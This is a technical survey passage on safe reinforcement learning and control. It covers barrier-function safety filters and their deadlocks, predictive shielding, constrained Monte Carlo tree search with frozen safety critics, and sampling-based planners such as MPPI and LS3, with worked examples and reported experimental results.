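In one simulation, a car had to drive past an elliptical obstacle to a goal 54 units away in as few time steps as possible. The initial run took 39 steps, and the next five took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16. A second solver, started from the final path, returned the same path. This result supports local optimality, but the check could not have found a better route elsewhere. The theorem does not cover this example because the obstacle makes the problem non-convex. The car also has three state variables and only two controls, so it cannot reach every nearby state in one step.

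The sampled safe set grows with every run. If it stopped growing after the initial run, the safety argument would still hold, but each later run would repeat the 21-step drive. In this example, all the improvement from 21 steps to 16 came from continuing to add safe states.

The results are stronger for linear systems. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) replaces the recorded states with all weighted averages of them, which makes each planning problem convex and much faster to solve. Its theorem states that if the runs converge, the limit is globally optimal, but this requires a further condition. *On the Optimality and Convergence Properties* (Rosolia, Lian and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample that satisfies the theorem's stated assumptions. A point on a line starts 14 units from its target and has a maximum acceleration of 1.5. The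 controller converged to a slightly suboptimal path with a horizon of three steps and reached the optimum with four.

Rosolia and colleagues also give a condition that an engineer can check after the runs converge. In any window of N − 1 steps that starts after the first action, the equations of motion, the fixed end points and the limits that the path touches must be independent of one another. The window then has only one possible set of KKT multipliers, so overlapping windows must agree on them, and the proof can join the windows into a single optimal path. For example, with a horizon of four, the planning problems that start at times 0 and 1 both assign a multiplier of 0.66 to the acceleration limit at time 1. With a horizon of three, six equations already determine the six unknowns in the two-step window. An acceleration at its limit adds a seventh condition, so independence fails.

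When the condition holds, the cost strictly decreases with every run until the path is globally optimal. The proof covers linear dynamics and quadratic costs, so it does not extend to planners that use a neural world model. But such planners probably share the practical limitation that a plan may stop changing only because the horizon is too short to find the next improvement.

### The smallest correction, and why it can stop a robot

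A safety filter often has no access to the task reward. It receives a proposed action and looks for the closest permitted action. Barrier functions usually produce linear constraints, for which there is exactly one closest action and a solver can find it. The correction is then a global optimum of the filter's own problem, but this guarantees nothing about the task return. If the robot proposes route A, which shares most of its streets with C, the filter picks C as the closest safe route even though B has a higher return.

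The derivation in Risk-Triggered Search by Deng and colleagues shows how a correct filter can bring a robot to a halt. Suppose the robot proposes a movement of size v straight into a wall. The filter may replace it with a movement of size w along the wall. The two directions are perpendicular, so the squared distance between the proposal and the replacement is

$$v^2+w^2 ,$$

which is smallest at w = 0. The closest safe action is to stop. At the next step the robot is in the same place, makes the same proposal and receives the same correction, so it never moves again. The safety model has made no mistake.

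Deng and colleagues add a term that penalises a change in the size of the movement:

$$v^2+w^2+(w-v)^2 \;=\; 2\Big(w-\frac{v}{2}\Big)^2+\frac{3}{2}v^2 .$$

The total is now smallest at w = v/2, where it is 1.5v², compared with 2v² for stopping. The robot therefore moves along the wall at half its proposed speed. A safe proposal stays unchanged, because the total is zero only when the replacement equals the proposal.

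The added term does not indicate which way the robot should go. Suppose its policy always heads straight for a goal behind the middle of the wall. Once the robot has moved a little to the right, the policy's proposals point partly to the left, so the modified distance favours moving left. The robot may then step back and forth around the same spot. A policy that already proposes a way round the wall would avoid this.

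Control theorists have studied the same deadlock in barrier-function controllers, under the name undesired equilibria. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays once it arrives. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) take a controller that would bring the system to its goal from anywhere and add a filter that makes the smallest correction needed for safety. They prove that every undesired equilibrium lies on the edge of the safe region. When the filter intervenes, it lets the barrier function h fall at exactly the permitted rate α(h). At an equilibrium h is not changing, so α(h) must be zero, which happens only at h = 0, the edge of the safe region.

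For a robot that can move directly in any direction, the uncorrected movement at such a point heads straight out of the safe region, and the correction cancels it exactly. The wall is the simplest case. Neither changing α nor choosing a different barrier function for the same safe region removes these equilibria.

Whether an equilibrium matters in practice depends on its stability. The robot converges to a stable equilibrium from nearby states, but it reaches a saddle only from a few exact starting points, and the slightest disturbance lets it escape. If a robot in the plane heads straight for its goal and meets an obstacle, the filter makes it slide along the obstacle in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal. It gets trapped wherever its distance to the goal has a local minimum along the side of the obstacle facing away from the goal. On a round pillar, the point directly opposite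 the goal is the farthest from it, so that point is a saddle and the robot nearly always slips past.

A long wall, by contrast, can trap the robot. Take an elliptical wall 10 metres long and 1 metre thick, with the goal 3 metres from its centre. The middle of the wall's far side is 3.5 metres from the goal and the ends are about 5.8 metres from it, so a robot behind the wall slides to the middle and stays there. There is also a saddle near each end. Having one stable point and two saddles agrees with a general result by Mestres and colleagues that, for one bounded obstacle in the plane, if every undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle, there is exactly one more saddle than there are stable points.

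Their other examples are harder to avoid. Stable undesired equilibria can occur when the safe region is convex, and for one non-convex obstacle they occur with every controller that would otherwise reach the goal. In three dimensions, the filter can also leave the system circling a spherical obstacle forever.

Putting progress into the same optimisation only partly solves the problem. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2021) studies a controller with a hard barrier constraint and a softer requirement to approach the goal. The controller's KKT conditions give every state in which it can stop. Because it may give up some progress to save effort, it can stop in the interior of the safe region, far from any obstacle. A modified version in the paper removes all the undesired equilibria in the interior, but only one of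 the two types of undesired equilibria on the edge.

### Whether looking further ahead helps

A planner can find a route round a wall that starts with a few steps sideways, but a filter that corrects one action at a time cannot. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, improves on an earlier method, model predictive shielding. That earlier method, like the one by Yun and colleagues, allows a learned policy's action only if the next state is recoverable, meaning that a backup policy could still bring the robot to safety in simulation. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. It usually brakes, so the robot can stop in front of an obstacle that it could have driven round.

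The dynamic version consults a planner before it resorts to the backup policy. The planner considers only sequences in which every state is recoverable, and maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{i}r(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^{n}\hat Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where Q̂ is the learned policy's estimate of the task reward still to come. If the planner finds nothing, the backup policy acts as before, so the safety guarantee still holds.

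The paper's optimality theorem concerns recovery regret, the expected loss of return when the shield intervenes, compared with the best possible action. As the planner draws more and more samples, the regret shrinks at least in proportion to γⁿ under mild assumptions. For a single state s and the planner's chosen action a, the proof gives

$$V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\;\le\;2B\gamma^{n}+e_m .$$

V* and Q* are the best achievable returns before and after committing to the action, B is the largest error in Q̂ at states n steps away, and e_m is how far the planner falls short of its own optimum with m samples.

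The bound is weak for short horizons. The experiments used n = 5. With a discount of, say, 0.99, the factor 2γⁿ is then about 1.9, so the loss may be almost twice the error in Q̂. Reducing the factor to 0.1 would take about 300 steps, while the number of plans to search grows exponentially with the horizon. The proof also assumes that the planner could have chosen the optimal plan, which is true only if that plan stays within recoverable states. The theorem therefore bounds the distance to the best policy that the recoverability check allows. A weak backup policy makes fewer states recoverable and so lowers this optimum.

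The planner helped considerably in simulation. Across eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened an average of about 21 times per episode, compared with about 90 for the older shield. These averages come from the results for the individual tasks and match the paper's headline reduction of 76 per cent, though the averages in its text are 24.7 and 124.1. In the hardest task, the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls. When it controlled its acceleration directly, it earned a return of 13.0 with the dynamic shield and −0.9 with the older one, which kept pushing it back from the first opening. The older shield scored higher on a simple task of driving a weak car up a hill, with 85.1 compared with 81.2 for the dynamic shield.

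The planner depended heavily on Q̂. Early in training, when Q̂ was still poor, the robot sometimes got past the first wall and then got stuck at the second. Planning one step ahead did not work, but a short horizon performed as well as a longer one once the policy had settled.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) tests a related idea on small grids. The agent first learns a table of values for every state and action, together with a model of the transitions, and then acts in a changed grid. The method assumes a verified safety controller that identifies which actions are safe there. If the agent's preferred actions are not safe for the next N steps, the shield copies the table's values for nearby states. It updates the copy in simulation, replacing unsafe actions as it would in the actual grid, and then chooses an action from the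 updated copy. The original table stays fixed, while the agent keeps updating the transition model with what it observes.

The agent never breaks a safety constraint if it starts in a state the safety controller covers, because it executes only verified actions. For optimality, the transition model must also be complete, N must be large enough to cover everything the agent can reach, the grid must not change, and the learning settings must be suitable. The updated copy then converges to the best values available under the shield.

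In one test, new obstacles blocked the path the agent had learned. The agent collided when it had no shield, and stood still forever when it had a shield that only stopped it. With the predictive shield, it circled in a small loop at N = 0 and reached the goal at N = 1. Averaged over several starting cells, its paths were 6.2 per cent longer than the shortest path at N = 1 and 4.6 per cent longer at N = 2, partly because the agent sometimes acts at random to escape loops. Each step took about 1.2 seconds at N = 1 and 1.8 seconds at N = 2.

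Stopping worked better in a second test, where a gate on the shortest path stayed closed until the third time step. With the simple shield, the agent waited at the gate and finished in the shortest possible time, while with the predictive shield with N = 1 it took 5.8 per cent longer. Jin and colleagues point out that going round would have been better if the gate had stayed closed until step 7 or later.

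Looking ahead can remove a deadlock, but a few steps are enough only if the values at the end of the plan guide the agent in the right direction. In both methods, a task value learned beforehand or at the same time provided this guidance. A guarantee is also harder to satisfy over a longer horizon when other things move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half the cells in the grids that Jin and colleagues used, and a shield that must guarantee safety would have to avoid all 25.

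Neither method relies on a learned safety score. Banerjee and colleagues need an exact deterministic simulator and a working backup policy, and keep both fixed while the task policy learns. Jin and colleagues need a verified controller that already has the locations of the new obstacles. If a frozen safety critic replaced these components in either method, the planner could still find a route around the wall, but the proof of safety would no longer apply, because safety would depend on the critic being correct about every state along the detour.

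## Simulation experiments with tree search

C-MCTS, by Parthasarathy and colleagues, adds frozen safety critics to Monte Carlo tree search, which plans many steps ahead by simulating possible futures one after another and building them into a tree. The critics prune branches as the tree grows. They are not guaranteed to be correct, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments in small grid worlds.

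### How the tree grows

Nodes of the tree are states and branches are actions, with the agent's current state at the root. The planner repeats four steps, which *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) summarises:

1. Selection: follow promising branches from the root down to a leaf.
2. Expansion: add a new branch at the leaf.
3. Simulation: play on from there with a simple default policy to estimate the return.
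4. Backpropagation: update the average return and visit count of every branch on the path.

When time runs out, the agent executes the best action at the root, observes the new state and searches again.

A popular selection rule, UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}},$$

where Q is now the average return of the action so far, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts tries of the action, and C sets how much the planner explores. Suppose the planner has visited a state 100 times and C is √2. An action with 80 tries and an average of 0.6 scores 0.94. One with 20 tries and an average of 0.5 scores 1.18, so the planner tries it next. The rule contains no term for cost.

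### Limiting cost without a learned critic

A simple way to add a cost limit is to average the simulated costs of each action and refuse any action whose average is too high. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used this method as a baseline. On four versions of Rocksample, a benchmark in which a rover collects rocks, the baseline's average cost was between 12.7 and 16.3 against a limit of 1. Early simulations behave more or less at random and incur large costs, so every action appears to be over the limit, and the baseline then picks one at random. Ruling out actions this way requires a cost estimate that assumes sensible behaviour later on, which a pretrained critic can supply.

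Instead of pruning, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues proposed subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. After every simulation, it raises λ if the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. If several actions then score equally well, it randomises between them so that the expected cost meets the limit. Lee and colleagues call the algorithm CC-POMCP. Parthasarathy and colleagues use it as their baseline under the name CC-MCP.

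CC-MCP has no pretrained safety model. It has to tune λ during operation, which takes many simulations and makes the search explore both safe and unsafe branches. Its cost estimates also come from the planner's simulator, so errors in the simulator carry over into the estimates.

### Training the critics

C-MCTS moves the tuning of λ into a training phase that uses an accurate simulator. In round k, a tree search plans for the penalised reward r − λc, and the resulting runs have an average discounted cost V_k. With d as the cost limit and α₀ as a step size, the multiplier then changes by

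$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\lambda+\frac{\alpha_0}{k}\,(V_k-d).$$

The loop ends when V_k lies between d − ε and d, where ε is a small tolerance. The agent drives recklessly when λ is low and cautiously when λ is high, so some recorded runs exceed the limit and others stay within it. The runs therefore include many states in which the choice of action determines whether the agent stays within the limit.

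Several neural networks then learn to predict future cost from these runs, using the same kind of recursion as SQRL's critic. The average of their predictions is the cost estimate, and the standard deviation measures how much the predictions differ. The planner uses the new critics in another round of tuning, and the process repeats until the agent stays within the limit in the accurate simulator. The critics are then frozen, and the planner runs without the multiplier in a simulator that needs less compute.

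The stopping rule can fail when the best policy is a random mixture. In the delivery example, the preferred route switches from A to B at a multiplier of about 11.1, and the failure probability drops from 0.20 to 0.02. With a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01, no multiplier gives a failure probability between 0.04 and 0.05. A tolerance of 0.04 would accept B. Parthasarathy and colleagues used tolerances of 0.1 and 0.3 in tests with a limit of 1.

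Each multiplier also produces a different policy, and the critics train on runs from all of these policies. Parthasarathy and colleagues acknowledge that some runs overstate or understate the cost of an action, but report that the ensemble and the repeated rounds made the correct costs predominate. Critics trained with shorter searches still led to violations later, because they had learned the costs of a worse policy than the one they later evaluated.

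### The pruning test

C-MCTS changes only the expansion step. For a leaf t steps below the root, it adds the discounted costs on the path to the critics' prediction for each possible action a, and prunes the action if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{i}c(s_i,a_i)+\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a)\;>\;d .$$

It applies this test only if the standard deviation of the critics' predictions is at most σ_max. Otherwise it ignores the prediction.

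In this invented example, the limit is 1, γ is 0.95 and σ_max is 0.5. The leaf is three steps deep, and the only cost on the way was 0.4 at the second step, which is discounted to 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Predictions at the leaf are multiplied by 0.95³, or about 0.857.

| Action | Mean predicted cost | Standard deviation | Estimated total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Kept |
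| Straight | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.15 | Pruned |
| Right | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.75 | Kept |

The planner prunes "straight" because its predicted cost is slightly over the limit, but keeps "right", which has by far the highest predicted cost, because the critics' predictions for it differ.

The pseudocode has no fallback for a root at which every action fails the test. It also covers only a single decision, so it doesn't show how the limit shrinks as the agent incurs real costs. CC-MCP recomputes its limit after each real action. Without an update like this, an agent could use up the full limit again at every step.

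### Rocksample

In Rocksample (n, m), a rover crosses an n-by-n grid containing m rocks, some good and some bad. The rover is given the rocks' locations and has a sensor that measures their quality more reliably from close by. It earns 10 points for each good rock and for leaving the grid on the right, and loses 10 for each bad rock. In the version that Parthasarathy and colleagues used, each measurement costs 1 and the total discounted cost may not exceed 1. A measurement at the start uses the whole budget. After 14 steps, two consecutive measurements fit within it, because discounting reduces their costs to about 0.49 and 0.46.

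| Task | CC-MCP return | CC-MCP iterations | C-MCTS return | C-MCTS iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 7) | 13.72 | 2²⁰ | 13.93 | 2¹⁰ |
| (7, 8) | 9.83 | 2²⁰ | 11.0 | 2¹⁰ |
| (11, 11) | 5.26 | 2²⁰ | 7.14 | 2¹⁰ |
| (15, 15) | not reached | – | 14.29 | 2⁸ |

On the (7, 8) task, C-MCTS earned about 12 per cent more reward than CC-MCP, using 1,024 planning iterations where CC-MCP used roughly a million. The reduction in total computation is smaller than the iteration counts alone would indicate, because C-MCTS had already run a tree search at every step of its training episodes and evaluates several neural networks whenever it expands a leaf.

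Over 100 episodes per task, C-MCTS kept its average cost just below the limit, while CC-MCP stayed well below it and earned a lower return. Parthasarathy and colleagues also ran an ordinary tree search with the best multiplier set in advance. Its return was higher than CC-MCP's and its average cost was near the limit, but many episodes exceeded the limit. C-MCTS had the fewest violations of the three although it operated closest to the limit, probably because its critics' predictions vary less than averages of random simulations.

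The cost in Rocksample is an unusual sort of danger, however, because it depends only on how often the rover measures. A simple counter could enforce the budget exactly. The critics have to predict how much the rover will measure later, so Rocksample is a good test of budgeting but a poor test of whether a critic can recognise a hazard.

Parthasarathy and colleagues also trained critics in simulators that overstated the sensor's accuracy, with a maximum error of 11.7 or 32.5 per cent. The agent was safer with the smaller error. They attribute the violations to critics that had learned to rely too heavily on the sensor.

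### The wind that the planner could not simulate

In Safe Gridworld, the agent starts near the bottom left of an 8-by-8 grid and has to reach the top right corner without entering certain unsafe squares. Wind blows along the top row and can push the agent down a square whatever action it takes. The probability of a push is 0.3 in the real environment and 0.25 in the simulator used to train the critics, while the planner's simulator has no wind.

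CC-MCP planned with the windless simulator and used both the route along the top and the one up the right-hand side. It violated the constraint in 11 per cent of episodes, even with 2²⁰ iterations. C-MCTS used 2⁹ iterations, kept to the two right-hand columns and had no violations in 100 episodes. That result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The experiment shows that a frozen critic can give a planner information about a hazard that the planner's simulator lacks. It is less useful for comparing algorithms, since CC-MCP had no access to any simulator with wind. It is also a mild test of distribution shift. The critics were trained with wind that was slightly too weak, but the right-hand route was probably safer at either strength. A harder test would make the safer route depend on whether the wind probability is 0.25 or 0.3.

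### Disagreement works as permission

The ensemble in C-MCTS makes the search less careful, because actions with untrusted predictions stay in the tree. The algorithm first sets aside the predictions it can't trust, then looks for unsafe actions among the rest, and expands every action it has not found unsafe. Ensembles are usually meant to make a system more careful, on the reasoning that networks trained on the same data will disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

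An ablation on the (7, 8) task confirms this reading. The average cost stayed within the limit when σ_max was 0.5. Lowering σ_max to 0.1, which requires closer agreement, pushed the average cost over the limit and led to far more violations. If disagreement led to pruning, the stricter setting should have removed more actions and lowered the cost. In the invented example, with σ_max at 0.1, the planner would also discard the prediction for "straight" and keep all three actions.

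A higher σ_max brings more predictions into use, but the actions that remain exempt are those for which the critics' predictions differ most. Parthasarathy and colleagues expect these to be inputs unlike the training data, and note that tree search tends to reach such inputs because it explores so widely. If an exempt branch has a high estimated return, the selection rule will keep choosing it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same behaviour in planners with learned dynamics, which may repeatedly choose branches where the model's predictions are too optimistic. In C-MCTS this can happen without optimistic predictions, because an action is exempt when the critics' predictions differ enough, even if they are all above the cost limit.

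One fix is to add the standard deviation to the mean before testing. The totals in the example become 0.89 for "left", 1.32 for "straight" and 2.35 for "right", so only "left" remains. But an agent in unfamiliar surroundings may then prune every action, which makes the missing fallback more important.

### A feasibility argument that needs retraining

Parthasarathy and colleagues sketch an argument that training converges to a feasible solution. If a critic overestimates the cost of an action, the planner prunes a safe branch and becomes more cautious than necessary. If the critic underestimates the cost, the planner may follow the branch in the accurate simulator and violate the limit there. That run becomes training data, so later critics will no longer underestimate the cost of that action. Over many rounds, the underestimates that the planner encounters disappear.

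The last step fails once the critics are frozen, because violations after deployment don't lead to retraining. The argument also covers only the states and actions that the planner visited in the accurate simulator. Even there, it assumes that the search finds the optimal policy in every round, which tree search guarantees only as the number of simulations approaches infinity. Retraining a neural network on one set of actions can also change its predictions for others, so a round that removes one underestimate can create another.

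Overestimating risk can also be harmful. Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth route, D, with a return of 7 and a failure probability of 0.3, which the critic wrongly estimates at 0.03. The critic correctly rejects A. If it also accepts B, the error about D does no harm, because the planner still chooses B for its return of 8. But if the critic overestimates the risk of B, the planner discards B and takes D, since the safe route C returns only 5.

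### What the grids can show

In small, discrete problems, researchers can count every violation and control exactly how two simulators differ. A map of visited squares also shows why one planner was safer than another, as it did in Safe Gridworld. But these problems leave out much of what makes a safety model hard to learn. The agent knows its own position and doesn't have to interpret camera images. On the (7, 8) task it has 13 possible actions, so the planner can use the critics to evaluate all of them at every leaf. A planner for a robot arm with continuous controls would have to sample actions, and might not sample a safe one.

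Given enough iterations, tree search finds the best policy only among the branches that remain after pruning, and only as measured in the planner's own simulator. In Safe Gridworld, that simulator has no wind, so the planner may overestimate the value of a route that survives pruning. In Rocksample, returns kept rising with more iterations, so the searches had not converged. The simulation step also does not use the critics, so a leaf's estimated return may come partly from moves that the planner would prune if the tree reached them.

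### Later planners

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) also puts a learned safety model inside a tree search. It alternates planning and training for many rounds to produce a network that predicts the return, a good policy and the probability of failure. When the finished system plans, the network stays fixed but the risk threshold at each node changes. The threshold rises when the action just explored looks riskier than the threshold and falls when the action looks safer, but it never goes below the target.

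On a localisation task with a target failure probability of 0.01, the full system failed in 1 per cent of runs, while a version with a fixed threshold failed in 66 per cent. On a simulated problem of storing carbon dioxide underground, with a target of 0.05, the figures were 5 and 69 per cent. Moss and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold can leave the planner with no acceptable action. Every action then scores zero, and risk no longer influences the choice. Their rule can only loosen the threshold, and it never sets it below the lowest risk available, so the least risky action always passes. This probably explains part of the gap, although the two versions also trained separate networks.

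The trained policy did nearly as well without any search. On the localisation task, it failed in 1 per cent of runs, the same as the full system, and its average return was 12.9 compared with 13.1. Search without the networks failed in every run of the carbon storage task.

Other work changes when pruning can happen. C-MCTS tests an action only once, at expansion. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) deletes an action as soon as a new simulation shows it breaking the constraint, and corrects the averages further up the tree. Whenever the search stops, the remaining actions have passed every simulation so far. By contrast, methods that tune a multiplier satisfy the constraint only in the limit. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) prunes at expansion in searches guided by language models.

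*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) presents a planner that penalises actions with uncertain outcomes. It limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent, instead of the average over all outcomes. A second version, W-MCTS, adds a margin to this estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so rarely visited states are treated as more dangerous. Neither version uses a frozen critic. The guarantee for W-MCTS is loose unless the margin is large. If the constant that sets the margin is 1, the guaranteed probability of safety is at most about 73 per cent.

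In simulated motorway driving, W-MCTS had an average cost of 0.24 in the worst 10 per cent of runs, compared with 0.56 for a baseline labelled C-MCTS. It is unclear which algorithm that baseline was, because Zhang and colleagues credit the idea of an offline safety critic to the paper that introduced CC-MCP, an algorithm that has no such critic. The result therefore doesn't show how W-MCTS compares with the method of Parthasarathy and colleagues.

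*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) recovers the random mixtures that pruning excludes. Its planner, T-UCT, stores at each node a curve of the best return available at each level of cost, then randomises between the two points on either side of the limit. In the delivery example these are B and A, so the planner would find the mixture that is optimal under the CMDP. After drawing a route, it uses that route's own risk as the new limit. The paper also shows that CC-MCP's way of updating the limit can violate the constraint even when the tree already contains a safe policy.

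They also tested much larger problems. In one, with about 10²¹ states, a vehicle drives through Manhattan and decides which maintenance requests to accept. CC-MCP refused almost all of them and earned as little as a tenth of T-UCT's return, though it met the cost limit in more of the test settings than T-UCT did. T-UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74 per cent of settings and only slightly over it in the rest. These results support the complaint that CC-MCP is too cautious, but they also make it a weak baseline for judging C-MCTS's returns on Rocksample.

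T-UCT has no pretrained safety model. Its theorem guarantees that, if a feasible policy exists, enough iterations per decision will keep the expected cost from exceeding the limit by more than a chosen margin. Kurečka and colleagues plan to train networks to predict the curves. A planner that froze such networks could still choose mixtures, but the theorem would no longer protect it against errors in the predicted costs.

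## Experiments with planners that sample trajectories

Tree search suits an agent with a few possible actions, but a car or a robot arm has a continuous range of actions at every step. Its planner therefore usually samples whole action sequences at random, simulates each one and uses the results to decide what to try next. The cross-entropy method and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) are two common ways to do this. In both, a safety model can exclude a sampled plan or reduce its weight, but it cannot produce a safe plan that the planner never sampled.

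### How the two methods search

The cross-entropy method keeps a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for every action in the plan. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences from the distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence and compute its score.
3. Keep the best few, which are known as elites.
4. Set the mean and spread to those of the elites.

After a few rounds the distribution has narrowed around one plan. The robot executes the beginning of that plan and then replans.

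MPPI starts from a nominal plan, usually the previous solution shifted by one step, and adds random noise to it many times. It then averages all the noisy plans, giving cheap ones more weight. If plan u_j has cost S_j, the new plan is

$$u=\sum_j w_j\,u_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{-S_j/\lambda}}{\sum_i e^{-S_i/\lambda}} .$$

The temperature λ controls how evenly the weight is spread across plans. Three plans with costs of 10, 11 and 14 get about 72, 27 and 1 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 1, and about 39, 35 and 26 per cent at a temperature of 10.

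Yin and colleagues treat both methods as forms of variational inference MPC (VIMPC), which fits a simple distribution to an ideal one in which plans that score well on the objective are likely. The cross-entropy method weights its elite plans equally and discards the rest, whereas MPPI gives every plan some weight.

### Where the safety score enters

The simplest option is to add a fixed penalty to a plan's cost for every predicted state that the safety model rates unsafe. At a temperature of 1, a penalty of 10 multiplies a plan's weight in MPPI by about 0.00005. This practically removes the plan from the average, but the planner has already spent time simulating it. A graded penalty grows with the size of the violation.

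A rejection test discards whole plans, much as SQRL's mask discards single actions, and it also needs a fallback in case it rejects every plan. A terminal constraint applies only to the last predicted state, which must lie in a safe set.

While the simulations are running, resampling moves each failed one to the current state of a randomly chosen one that is still safe, and continues from there with the failed plan's remaining actions. Suppose that half of the sampled actions are unsafe at every step. Without resampling, a 15-step plan has a 1 in 32,768 chance of being safe, so a batch of 30 contains a safe plan less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With resampling, the planner runs out of safe simulations only if all 30 fail at the same step, which has a chance of about one in a billion at each step. In an example of this kind, Yin and colleagues prove that the variance of the planner's estimate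 grows exponentially with plan length when there is no resampling. With resampling and enough samples, the variance stays bounded.

### Why the average of two safe plans can be unsafe

Suppose a robot drives towards a goal behind a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre. One sampled plan passes 1.5 metres to the left of the pillar's centre and another passes 1.5 metres to the right. Both are safe. If they score equally on the planner's objective, MPPI gives them equal weight, their sideways movements cancel, and the new plan goes straight into the pillar.

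A small difference in cost between the two plans does not stop their average from hitting the pillar. If the left plan costs 10 and the right one 11, at a temperature of 1, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The average then passes 0.69 metres to the left of the centre, still inside the pillar. For the average to clear the pillar, the left plan needs at least five times the weight of the right one, which requires a cost difference of 1.6. At a lower temperature, a smaller difference is enough, but the result then depends on very few samples.

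The cross-entropy method has the same weakness when its elites lie on both sides of an obstacle, because the new mean falls between them. Later rounds may settle on one side, but nothing guarantees it. Yin and colleagues prove that the average is safe if the safe action sequences form a convex set, meaning that every mixture of two safe sequences is also safe. They call this assumption unrealistic, since it fails whenever the robot can pass an obstacle on either side.

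### LS3: a learned safe set that keeps changing

Rosolia and Borrelli's controller stored every state from which a run had reached the goal, and required each plan to end in this "safe set". A robot that sees through a camera never receives the same image twice, so it cannot look states up in a list. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with a classifier. An encoder compresses each 64-by-64 image into 32 numbers, and the classifier uses these to estimate whether the state is in the safe set.

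States from successful runs get the label 1. A state from a failed run may also have been safe if the robot only went wrong later, so the training target for states from failed runs is the classifier's own score for the next state, multiplied by a factor such as 0.9. States that lead into the safe set then get high scores even when the run ended badly.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method. For each decision in simulation, it draws 1,000 sequences of three or five actions, simulates each 20 times, keeps the best 100 and repeats this for five rounds, for a total of 100,000 short simulations. The terminal constraint requires a plan to end in the safe set, and no state along the plan may have an estimated violation probability above 0.2. Plans that fail either test receive a large negative reward. If no plan ends in the safe set, the planner multiplies the classifier's threshold by 0.8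 and restarts the search. The robot therefore always has a plan to follow, but the terminal constraint is weakest when safe plans are hardest to find.

LS3 freezes only the image encoder. After every ten runs in simulation, it uses new data to update the world model, the value function, the safe set and the classifiers for goals and violations. LS3 is therefore an early test of planning with a learned safe set, but it provides no evidence about planning with a frozen one.

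The table shows rates over all training runs, averaged over ten repetitions of the training, with and without the terminal constraint.

| Task | Success, LS3 | Violations, LS3 | Success, no safe set | Violations, no safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8% | 0.5% | 81.8% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with an arm | 87.0% | 10.2% | 73.6% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 10.7% | 36.6% | 12.2% |

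The safe set improved both the success rate and the violation rate on every task. LS3's advantage over other algorithms was less clear. On the pushing task, a learner that started from demonstrations and used no planner violated the constraint in 3.3 per cent of runs and succeeded in 42.5 per cent. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the low violation rate to less successful agents spending less time near danger. This can't be the whole explanation, because LS3 had one violation for every six successes and the other learner had one for every thirteen.

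Performance on this task also fell when the safe-set threshold was very strict, because the planner exploited peaks in the classifier's output. A planning horizon of three steps worked best. With a long horizon, errors in the world model built up and the robot could no longer complete the task reliably.

Wilcox and colleagues also tested LS3 on a surgical research robot that had to guide a cable round an obstacle. LS3 found a faster route than those in its demonstrations. Two other algorithms failed to learn the task and violated the constraint more often than LS3, although each algorithm had only three training runs.

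### Neural Shield VIMPC: a barrier learned before driving

Yin and colleagues train their safety model offline and keep it fixed while the car drives. For each state, a network learns to predict the smallest safety margin the car would have if it kept following a given driving policy. If the network were exact, its predictions would always form a valid barrier function. Following the policy can never lower the smallest margin still to come, so the policy's action always satisfies the barrier condition. As with a safety critic, the safe region depends on the policy and shrinks if the policy brakes late.

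During planning, the system uses the lower of the network's output and the car's current margin, so a predicted state off the track never counts as safe, whatever the network outputs. The planner is MPPI with resampling and a graded penalty for violating the barrier condition.

The main simulations used AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale racing car. A collision meant touching the edge of the track, and a crash meant leaving it. In a test on an ordinary laptop processor, with a target speed of 12 metres per second, each controller sampled 30 plans of 15 steps. Shield MPPI, an older controller with a hand-written barrier, was also the policy the network learned from.

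| Controller | Crashes | Collisions | Decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Shield | 4% | 6% | 74 |
| Shield MPPI | 46% | 70% | 107 |
| MPPI | 98% | 100% | 130 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100% | 100% | 88 |

Neural Shield adds both the learned barrier and resampling to Shield MPPI, and other tests help separate their effects. With resampling alone, Shield MPPI needed 40 samples to match the collision rate it reached with 190 samples without resampling. On a track with extra obstacles, resampling greatly improved Shield MPPI, but it still performed worse than Neural Shield, so the learned barrier probably also contributed.

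When random disturbances pushed the car, every controller, including Neural Shield, touched the edge of the track in nearly every run, but Neural Shield almost never left the track. Its learned barrier kept the car from crashing but did not keep it inside the edge, which was the constraint the barrier was trained on.

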